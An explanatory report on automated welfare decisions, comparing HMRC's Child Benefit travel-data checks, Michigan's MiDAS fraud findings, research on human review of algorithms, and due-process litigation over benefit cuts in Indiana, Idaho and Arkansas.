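### Other changes that affected the results

The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout the Home Office searched five years of records, which HMRC had not planned. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun.

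A longer window brings in people who did live abroad but have since returned. It also produced some cases in which the supposed absence came before the child was born. The longer window may partly explain why staff cleared 22 percent of people from payroll records in the rollout but only 13 percent in the pilot, because a parent with an unexplained flight in 2021 has had four years to collect British payslips. The simplified check was also more lenient, which may account for some of the difference.

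HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible findings mainly to a change in late October, when claimants could start confirming by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. Excluding people cleared from payroll records, about half of those in the rollout were found ineligible, compared with 61 percent in the pilot. At the pilot's rate, HMRC would have found about 2,000 more people ineligible. Some of those 2,000 may be emigrants who had their benefit restored by falsely saying on the phone that they lived in the UK. Others may be eligible people who would have lost the benefit in the pilot because they couldn't find the right papers. Some of the gap may also come from the five-year window. The totals don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

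The new letter probably had the opposite effect, because it made it harder for eligible people to prove their case. In the pilot, HMRC had used a form with 14 questions. For the rollout, it sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page letter with 73 questions, and asked for bank statements, travel tickets and letters from a school and a doctor. It did this because some parents living in Europe can still claim under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. But it sent the same letter to British families who had been on holiday, and it had not tested the form on anyone.

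### How many "ineligible" people simply did not reply

HMRC ends the benefit of anyone who does not respond, so its ineligible count mixes people whom it showed to be living abroad with people it never heard from. HMRC has not published the split. The monthly figures in Marks's letter give a rough idea:

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
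| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |

Of the cases closed by the end of December, 8 percent found the claimant ineligible. Of those closed in January and February, about 90 percent did. HMRC had given people four extra weeks to send evidence, and by then it seems to have been closing the cases of those who had never replied.

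Marks said nearly as much at a Treasury Committee hearing on January 13, transcribed in *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). He described about 5,600 open cases in which the claimant had not responded to letters or calls and was therefore "deemed to have left the country". HMRC cleared only about 900 people in January and February and had 500 cases open at the end, so at least 4,200 of the claimants who had not responded were probably counted as ineligible. At most, all 8,600 findings of ineligibility added in those two months were based on a lack of response. Such findings therefore make up between just under half and about nine-tenths of the final 9,300. The range is rough, partly because HMRC later corrected the figures Marks was using.

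Failure to reply is better evidence against a claimant here than it was under Robodebt. A family that has emigrated will not be at its British address to open the letter, and an eligible family will usually notice when the money stops. Pearson ignored HMRC's letter because she thought it was a scam, but got in touch when her payment didn't arrive. Many of the Australians who never saw their letters had left the benefit years earlier, so no missed payment could alert them.

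Still, some eligible people will have given up or missed the deadline. The number of claimants counted as ineligible had already fallen from 9,600 to 9,300 by July as people asked HMRC to reconsider, but reconsideration only corrects errors for those who ask.

The early figures were also misleading because HMRC was slow to close the cases of claimants who had not replied. At the January hearing, Marks reported that 71 percent of claimants were eligible and under 5 percent ineligible, though he correctly predicted that the ineligible share would end up between 30 and 50 percent. HMRC had also counted as eligible some cases it had never opened, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of HMRC's later correction.

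### Why the check went, and who decided

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Managers thought the newcomers could not reliably tell a real British job from a pension or a foreign posting, and moved the payroll check to the end of the process.

Operations staff, analysts and policy officials made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, where they also approved the longer letter. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the attendees had felt empowered to make such decisions. No single senior official owned the project, and nobody formally assessed what would happen to claimants if the check moved. The cross-government board gave the data sharing its final approval in July without hearing about the change. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter,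 while the board said it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

Officials later gave Parliament different explanations. Marks said HMRC had moved the check to streamline the process, while Tomlinson said it had been "inadvertently omitted". Tomlinson's account is hard to reconcile with a decision made at a workshop, though HMRC may well not have intended the consequences.

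HMRC did have a staffing problem, but the solution it found in October was already available in May. It trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November they had cleared 5,327 people. A simpler check misses a few more emigrants, but it is far better than no check. If each check cost £10 (an invented figure), checking all 23,794 people would cost about £238,000, or £45 for each family spared a wrongful suspension. A suspension stopped about £180 every four weeks for a family with two children. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during the rollout.

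HMRC had seen warnings in its own pilot. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. At the pilot's overall error rate, about 60 of the 129 matches would have been wrong, but 101 were, a gap too large to be chance. Anyone who had broken the results down by region would have seen it, so Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, was unconvincing when he told the Treasury Committee that there may have been too few Northern Irish cases for the problem to become apparent.

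An internal data protection assessment nevertheless rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. Officials thought appeals would deal with any errors. They did not consult Advice NI, an advice charity that HMRC helps fund. The charity says it would have warned them about Northern Ireland.

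During the rollout, HMRC tracked how many claims it found non-compliant and how much money it saved, but it had no targets for how claimants fared. It realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls rose and journalists and members of Parliament began asking questions. Complaints about Child Benefit had not risen. In an internal report in mid-November, HMRC still expected about 64 percent of cases to be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

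### The process since March 2026

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March with a different procedure:

| | First rollout | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | After suspension | Before any contact |
| Travel data | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payment | Stops when the enquiry opens | Stops if the claimant does not reply within a month |
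| First form | Up to 73 questions | 15 or 18 questions, which most people can answer in part |
| Proof of residence | Four kinds of document | Two, which claimants can send online |

Staff now also drop cases where the child was born after the absence or a Northern Irish claimant left through Ireland. They send the long questionnaire only to people whose first answers suggest that the withdrawal agreement may cover them, which seems right for a complicated rule that affects a minority. Someone who ignores the first letter still loses the payment after a month but gets another month to respond before HMRC decides. The suspension can therefore still alert people like Pearson, without stopping payments to everyone who would have answered a letter.

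HMRC also put a senior group in charge of Child Benefit compliance and at first opened only 50 new cases a week. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the closed cases ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with 39 percent in the first rollout. But the first rollout included thousands of people whom the payroll check now removes in advance. Without them the earlier figure was also about half, so the results do not yet show that the new procedure identifies emigrants more accurately. Later results may show this, because claims that turn out to be ineligible take longer to close.

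### Does the match still save money?

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. A family with two children receives about £2,340 a year, so this is nearly three years of payments to such a family. That is plausible because HMRC might otherwise have paid the benefit until the children were 16. If one in ten of the findings of ineligibility from January and February were wrong, the savings would fall by only about £5 million.

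HMRC also argues that it would be worse to ask all 6.9 million families to confirm periodically that they still live in the UK, because this would burden everyone to find a few emigrants, and some eligible families would fail to reply. It expected the travel data match to trouble less than 1 percent of families. This is a strong case for the match, and it would still hold if HMRC had also checked payroll records. Stopping payments to parents with jobs in Britain saved nothing, because HMRC had to pay the money back.

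The families' losses were also smaller than those under Robodebt, because HMRC restored and backdated the payments. It had done so for most eligible people by mid-November. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. That total is a poor measure of the harm, because HMRC compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress.

HMRC originally projected savings of £366 million over five years, about 14 times the cost. It now expects to save less, and has not yet calculated how the repairs and slower pace will affect costs. To make up some of the shortfall, it proposes to search for absences over a longer period, which is one of the changes it made by accident in 2025. Marks says HMRC will this time screen out people whose absence came before their claim began.

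## A person who decides: fraud findings in Michigan

HMRC's staff suspended Child Benefit by hand, which did little to protect parents with jobs. Michigan provides more direct evidence of how much human decisions help. Its unemployment agency rechecked more than 62,000 fraud findings and published separate results for those made by a computer alone and those involving staff. It reversed 85 percent of the computer's findings and 44 percent of those involving staff. The staff may have helped, but too many of the findings they were involved in were reversed for their involvement to count as a working check.

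Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job while they look for another. Claimants in Michigan confirm every week that they still qualify and report anything they earned. In October 2013 the state launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Until August 2015 it could take a fraud case from first suspicion to collection without human involvement. The software was fairly simple and followed decision trees that the agency supplied.

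An overpayment is fraud only if the person meant to deceive the agency. Someone who made an honest mistake has to repay the benefit, while someone who lied also owes a penalty. MiDAS had no programming to distinguish the two.

### From a pay record to garnished wages

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how a case usually went:

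1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had reported with what the claimant had said, and flagged any discrepancy. An examiner could also open a case, for example after an employer objected to a claim.
2. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the decision trees called for a finding of fraud. Certain answers had the same effect.
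4. MiDAS recorded the finding, usually at night, and sent out notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The higher rate applied to larger overpayments, with the line at $500.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the whole sum with interest.
6. If the claimant did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then garnished their wages, which means that it collected part of their pay.

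The discrepancy in the first step often came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and when the agency had no better data, it spread the total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly pay. The consequences were worse in Michigan because the average could make a claimant look overpaid and also make their truthful weekly reports look like lies.

Michigan's Auditor General examined the questionnaire in 2016. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) reports that the questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why they had thought they were entitled to them. A "yes" to the first question was reasonably counted as fraud. But the decision trees also counted a "no" as fraud if the claimant ticked any of three of the seven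 set answers to the second question. One of these was that they needed the money. Most people who claim unemployment benefits need the money, so this answer doesn't show whether they lied.

Of the 60 fraud findings the auditors checked, 46 concerned people who had not replied to the agency. There were 22 of these people, and their penalties totaled $184,795, or about $8,400 each. The sample is small, but it suggests that the agency based most of its fraud findings on a failure to reply. Its old questionnaire had warned people that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud. The new one left out this warning and the facts behind the accusation. The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended a clearer form, with a title that mentioned fraud and an estimate of what the person might owe. The auditors noted that the agency's attempts to reach people met the official requirements,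 but thought it should have tried harder.

Some of the accused did not get a questionnaire, according to an earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. The notices that followed a finding were also confusing. Two had the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person, while the other accused the person of misleading the agency without identifying any false statement. Neither mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

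Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, drew benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014, after a former employer claimed that she had quit voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it, but she did not respond. A year later the agency decided that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo had signed up for electronic notices, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. That was careless, but it is not evidence that she lied in 2013.

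Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, did misreport her wages, though she said it was a mistake. The agency wrote to her old address, recorded three fraud findings against her and demanded about $32,700. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. In 2017 she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of the original demand.

A federal appeals court was less critical of the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). The agency had sent notices to each of the four remaining plaintiffs, given them 30 days to protest, and taken no money from them until months or years later. The court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

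### Answers the software could not read

People who did reply could still lose, because MiDAS did not always have their replies. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted in Government Technology, cites internal records the newspaper obtained, which show that the agency had failed to move some old data into the new system. CSG reported in May 2014 that the original documents behind some older cases no longer existed. Officials would neither confirm nor deny the problem, but administrative law judges repeatedly encountered it. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately told the agency in August 2013 that he had quit his job. MiDAS went live less than two months later, and the agency accused him of fraud. The agency's representative conceded at his hearing that he had not committed fraud.

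Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it as a scanned image in a separate filing system. MiDAS could not read scanned documents, so it never processed his answer. A caseworker could have opened the file and read it in a minute or two.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency published its results in stages:

| Review | Findings checked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016: computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
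| Interim count, May 2017: some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final count, August 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, August 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final count, both groups | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the interim count from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 43,928 reversals come from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), and the other final figures from another agency statement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

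Other totals have been published, and most differ because they count different things. Michigan Public's *State review* gives 53,633 fraud cases for the whole period. Subtracting the 22,427 in the first review leaves about 31,000, which officials rounded to 30,000 in January 2017 and put at 28,000 in May. The Auditor General counted 60,324 findings on 47,350 claims by March 2015, since one claim could produce several findings. The final 62,784 covers cases with a fraud penalty and no appeal. Another 4,955 had gone through appeals, and the agency put the number of people at 49,910.

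The changes in the size of the two groups are harder to explain. Between the first review and the final count, the number of computer-only cases grew by almost 17,800, while the number involving staff fell by about 5,400. The agency may have left out cases that had gone to appeal, or moved some from one group to the other, but there is no explanation in its statements. If all 22,427 cases in the first review are among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. The computer was therefore probably wrong less often than the widely cited rate of 93 percent.

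The agency said that in most of the reversals in the 2017 review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They did not owe the penalty, which could be four-fifths of the bill, but many still owed the rest. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that MiDAS wrongly accused approximately 40,000 people, but that looks like the number of people whose cases were under review, including those whose findings the agency later confirmed.

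About 3,000 people shared in the $20 million settlement. The class was small partly because it covered only automated findings where the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023).

### What "staff involvement" meant

The agency said that staff did take part in the second group of cases. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (January 2017) describes these as cases that the computer flagged, with later "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". In May the agency wrote of "some level of staff involvement", and in August of cases referred to an investigator "for further review or action".

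The court records suggest that this involvement could be slight. MiDAS logged each stage of a case and marked a stage "batch" if the software had completed it. In Mendyk's file, a staff member had opened all three cases, but the decisions were marked "batch" and went through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had made them. When examiners decided cases themselves, they used the same decision trees as the software. These required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied, so an examiner who followed them would reach the same finding as the software.

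The agency's reasons for its reversals also show what staff had missed. The percentages below are from the interim count, and the case counts are calculated from them.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% | 4,950 |
| Claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
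| No overpayment at all | 5% | 340 |
| Judges had sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

Averaging alone accounts for about a third of the cases in that count. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer produced weekly figures, which many were slow to do. Some of these people may have lied about their earnings, but the agency had accused them without the evidence to show it, even though an examiner was involved.

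The gap between 85 and 44 percent is poor evidence of how much the staff contributed, because nobody assigned cases to the computer or to an investigator at random. The investigators may have received cases with more evidence, or more cases in which the claimant had replied, and either would lower the reversal rate even if the investigators did nothing useful. They also contacted claimants, so the figures combine the effect of a human decision with the effect of questioning the claimant. The agency carried out its reviews at different times, and it is unclear whether it applied the same standard each time. The figures do show that staff involvement was far from enough to prevent wrong findings.

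### Do officials defer to computers?

A common explanation for weak human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants decided on teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction about each teacher and evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three experiments.

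This is good evidence against the idea that officials find computers uniquely persuasive. But they could trust experts and algorithms equally and still trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful. None of the participants had a backlog to clear or a manager who wanted more fraud findings.

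A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test on real cases whether people follow a program's mistakes. County staff answer calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. For a time, a glitch made it show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did. They report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

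The staff did not know about the glitch, but they had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and they could look at the family's records themselves. The study shows that staff departed from the score more often when it misstated the risk, though it can't show that each override was right for the child. Even so, it is much stronger evidence for human review than anything from Michigan.

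Ben Green is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Worse, he argues, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe, so the government can adopt it and blame the reviewer when it goes wrong. He wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

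Michigan supports part of Green's argument. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The 22,589 cases that went to an investigator might well have satisfied that rule, yet the agency reversed 44 percent of them. But Allegheny County is a counterexample to the broader claim that people can't catch a computer's errors. Green's demand for evidence seems right for both places, since "human review" was a very different job in each. According to *How context matters* (2025), an article on frontline welfare staff, research had tended to focus on reviewers' cognitive limitations. In Michigan, the examiners' instructions and records seem to have mattered at least as much.

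### What a reviewer needs

| Reviewers | Evidence they could see | Power to act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt officers with Deanna Amato's file | Her own fortnightly earnings reports | None, unless she confirmed the reports in conversation | The false debt stood |
| HMRC officers in the 2024 pilot | Payroll records | Could drop the case | They cleared 527 people before any suspension |
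| Michigan examiners | Often only averaged wages | Decision trees dictated the finding if nobody replied | The agency reversed 44 percent |
| Allegheny County call staff | The allegation and the family's records | Could override, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | They followed wrong scores less often |

The reviewers who caught errors had evidence the computer had not used. This is probably the most important condition, because a person who sees only the computer's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with it. In Michigan the missing evidence was usually a weekly pay record or the claimant's own explanation. In its 2017 settlement of a separate lawsuit, the agency agreed to keep getting wage records that it could assign to particular weeks and to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud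 cases*, 2017).

A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what they see, which Amato's officers lacked. Michigan's examiners had a similar problem with the rule on silence. According to the District Court's second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended changing the decision trees so that fraud findings would rest on substantial evidence, but his superiors did not act on the recommendation.

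Disagreeing with the computer should not be much harder for a reviewer than agreeing with it. CSG had advised Michigan to have examiners review the system's recommended decisions, which would have been better than no review, but under its proposal examiners needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed. Allegheny County's staff overrode scores despite a similar requirement, so it does not always stop reviewers from disagreeing. The requirement is more worrying in an agency that wants more fraud findings and collects the penalties. CSG urged Michigan to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. With penalties of 400 percent, their reluctance was reasonable, and it had probably protected many people.

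If an agency requires a second signature on any decision, it should require one on accusations of fraud. An examiner who wrongly confirms fraud can leave a person owing five times the overpayment, while wrongly clearing someone loses the state only the overpayment itself, which it may still be able to recover later.

The last condition is time. The evidence for it is thinner, because none of these cases varied how long reviewers had, but the cost of that time can be estimated. The Auditor General's 60,324 findings over 18 months come to about 3,350 a month. If an examiner spent an hour on each and worked 150 hours a month, Michigan would have needed 22 or 23 examiners. At an illustrative $60 an hour, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, compared with the $47 million the state spent on MiDAS. If they had stopped only one finding in ten, the cost would have been $600 per finding stopped,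 while claimants in the auditors' sample who did not respond faced penalties averaging $8,400.

Michigan put people back in charge of fraud findings in August 2015, when the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off automated findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Before that, judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, and 21 percent of other appealed decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or modified 41 percent of appealed decisions of all kinds. The figures suggest that the agency's decisions improved, but they are not exactly comparable, because the decisions not upheld in the earlier period included cases that judges dismissed or sent back, and the agency had also made other changes.

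## Notice, reasons and appeal before payment stops

Some wrong decisions get past every check inside an agency. From then on, the claimant is usually the only person who knows the facts and has a reason to object. *Goldberg* gave American welfare recipients the right to object before their money stopped, but they can only use it if several steps work together:

| Step | What it lets a claimant do | How it fails without the others |
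|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that the agency plans to cut or refuse something | Without reasons, the claimant doesn't know what to dispute |
| Reasons | Find the mistake | Without time, the claimant can't get the document that proves it |
| Time | Gather proof | Without reasons, the claimant may gather the wrong papers |
| Continued payment | Get by until there is a ruling | Without a clear notice, the claimant may not appeal, and then the payment stops anyway |

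Michigan gave people 30 days to appeal a fraud finding but did not tell them which of their statements it thought was false, so the 30 days were of limited use.

Of these steps, continued payment depends most on the others, because claimants usually have to appeal quickly to get it. Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, requires states to send notice at least 10 days before a cut. Someone who appeals in time keeps the old benefit until the hearing. New applicants have no earlier benefit to keep, so they receive no benefit while they wait.

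### Indiana: "failure to cooperate"

When Indiana moved its welfare cases to call centres, it stopped assigning each applicant a caseworker. The Indiana Supreme Court described the new process in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). After an interview, an applicant for Medicaid, food aid or cash assistance received a form with ticked boxes showing which kinds of document the state wanted. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the applicants, the state could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents and refused anyone who left out even one.

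The refusal letter gave a code and a standard phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", but did not identify the missing document. Someone who had sent 24 papers out of 25 could not tell which one was missing, or whether the state had lost a paper they had already sent. Naming the document would have taken very little work, because the agency had to know what was missing before it could refuse the application.

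The state argued that the form and the letter together gave applicants all the detail they needed. The trial court accepted that the process as a whole was fair, but the Indiana Supreme Court did not. The state had sent the form before it assessed anyone's eligibility, so applicants could at best use it to guess why they had been refused. The judges relied on a 1974 federal ruling about welfare cuts in Illinois, in which the court reasoned that people tend to assume a government agency has its figures right, so many mistakes go uncorrected if the agency doesn't explain its decisions.

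The applicants won clearer denial letters, but the Indiana Supreme Court rejected their other argument, that federal law allowed the state to deny food aid only to people who refused to cooperate, not to people who merely failed to. The state could therefore keep denying aid over a missing document as long as it told applicants which one.

Some people needed help more than an explanation. Sheila Perdue, who had severe nerve damage in both ears, had to renew her benefits by telephone interview in December 2007. She could not hear the interviewer properly and asked to meet in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a help centre, where nobody helped her, and filled in the forms as well as she could. The state then ended her benefits, saying she had failed to cooperate. The judges held that the state had to accommodate her disability, though not necessarily by giving her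 a caseworker.

Perdue's lawyers at the ACLU of Indiana say that tens of thousands of people with severe disabilities received similar refusals, and that the state changed its application process after the ruling. The ruling came more than four years after her interview.

### Idaho: a budget that nobody could check

Idaho's Medicaid programme helps about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Every year the state's Department of Health and Welfare sets a budget for each person's support. In 2011 it cut some of these budgets, by as much as 42 percent, according to the *Class Action Complaint* published by the ACLU of Idaho.

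The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained the calculation in a *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited the person, filled in a six-page inventory of their needs and entered the answers into a computer program. The program started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments to reach a final figure.

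The department did not explain why a person's total had fallen since the year before. The assessor might have recorded that the person needed "assistance" with using the toilet when they needed "total support", an error that a doctor's letter could correct. Or the department might have assigned less money to the same answer, and then no letter would help. The person could not tell which had happened. According to the ACLU of Idaho's case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

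Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts and restored the earlier budgets. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld his order because a notice must contain the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

The lawsuit also let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts examine the formula, and they found that its data were poor. The department had begun with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more did not match any Medicaid number, and one record listed a budget of $24 million. The department's software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original records. The department replied that this was still a large enough sample. It could have been if the records had been lost at random, but one region was badly underrepresented.

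The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, which would be about 360 to 540 people. Those people depended on being able to appeal, and they faced several obstacles:

- A manager could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined.
- The department did not tell people why it had turned them down.
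- Hearing officers could send a case back for another look but could not change the budget themselves.
- Participants could not use the 20-page booklet in which the assessor had scored them as evidence at the hearing.
- The department had stopped paying service coordinators for advocacy in 2009, and 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

One coordinator, Penny Klossner, testified that a hearing usually took two to four hours, after many hours of preparation, and that none of her clients could manage it without help. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or volunteer could appeal, a department manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

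Participants needed the booklet to find mistakes, because the assessor copied scores by hand from one page to another and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Withholding it was still the most defensible of these obstacles, because the publisher worried about losing sales and about people learning which answers produced a larger budget. But Winmill pointed out that the department could show participants only the relevant pages and require them to keep those confidential.

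He held in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He also told the department to define "health and safety", give reasons when it turned someone down, and find each person a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. The department settled later that year. It now pays trained coordinators to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011 until a new formula is ready.

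Idaho still doesn't have that formula. The department chose a new assessment whose publisher would not let claimants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho reported, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In a second *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, although he acknowledged its serious efforts. He also noted that the plaintiffs' own lawyers had helped evaluate the assessment before the department chose it, and that nobody had thought to ask about the manual.

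The temporary protection has therefore lasted about 15 years. It has kept a bad formula from cutting people's support, but the delay has also hurt claimants. In 2022 legislators approved money for improved services under the settlement. In January 2026 the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* described the department as "back to square one" and listed that money as a possible cut.

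### Arkansas: appeals that did not stop the cut

Arkansas pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing through a Medicaid programme called ARChoices. The programme served about 8,800 disabled people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup*. Until 2016 a state nurse judged how many hours of care each person needed. The Department of Human Services then switched to an algorithm that set the hours by sorting people into groups based on their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire. Most people got fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the newspaper's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

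Plaintiffs in a later case said that about half of the recipients lost hours. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, plaintiffs in an earlier suit alleged an average loss of 43 percent, which would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with Ethel Jacobs in November 2016 that the department had not properly explained the cut to her care hours. But it rejected her other argument, that the department had no clear standards for deciding how much care people got, so she was not entitled to a different way of calculating her hours. The judge had already declined to stop the algorithm for everyone, and his temporary order in July 2016 protected only Jacobs's care (Justia, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016).

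Seven other recipients got the algorithm stopped on different grounds. They argued in state court that the department had adopted its rule without giving the public enough detail about the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Judge Wendell Griffen agreed in May 2018 and barred the department from using the algorithm. His ruling helped far more people than Jacobs's victory, but the department could in principle bring the same algorithm back by adopting the rule properly. It promptly issued an emergency rule. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's highest court overturned that order in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

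The recipients' lawyers wanted the nurses to decide again, but a federal official replied that the government had not approved any other assessment method, according to the newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. So the state could not simply go back to the nurses once it had replaced them.

In January 2019 the department introduced another assessment, also based on an algorithm. The recipients' lawyers write in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that it found 30 percent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. One of them was Ginger Elder, who had been getting about 30 hours a week. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, sets out her allegations:

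- March 12, 2019: Elder heard from her local agency on ageing that the department was going to end her care.
- March 13: She appealed.
- March 15: The department issued the formal notice, with March 25 as her last day.
- March 25: The department had received her appeal by this date, but it ended her care anyway.
- May 26: Her time without care ended. The department later withdrew its decision.

The plaintiffs blamed the way the department had set up its computers, which cut a person's care no later than the tenth day after a notice unless staff intervened. To prevent the cut, several offices had to complete paperwork and enter data by hand. This took at least three working days, and nobody checked that every office had done it. Someone who appealed on the eighth or ninth day would probably have lost care even if every office had acted immediately.

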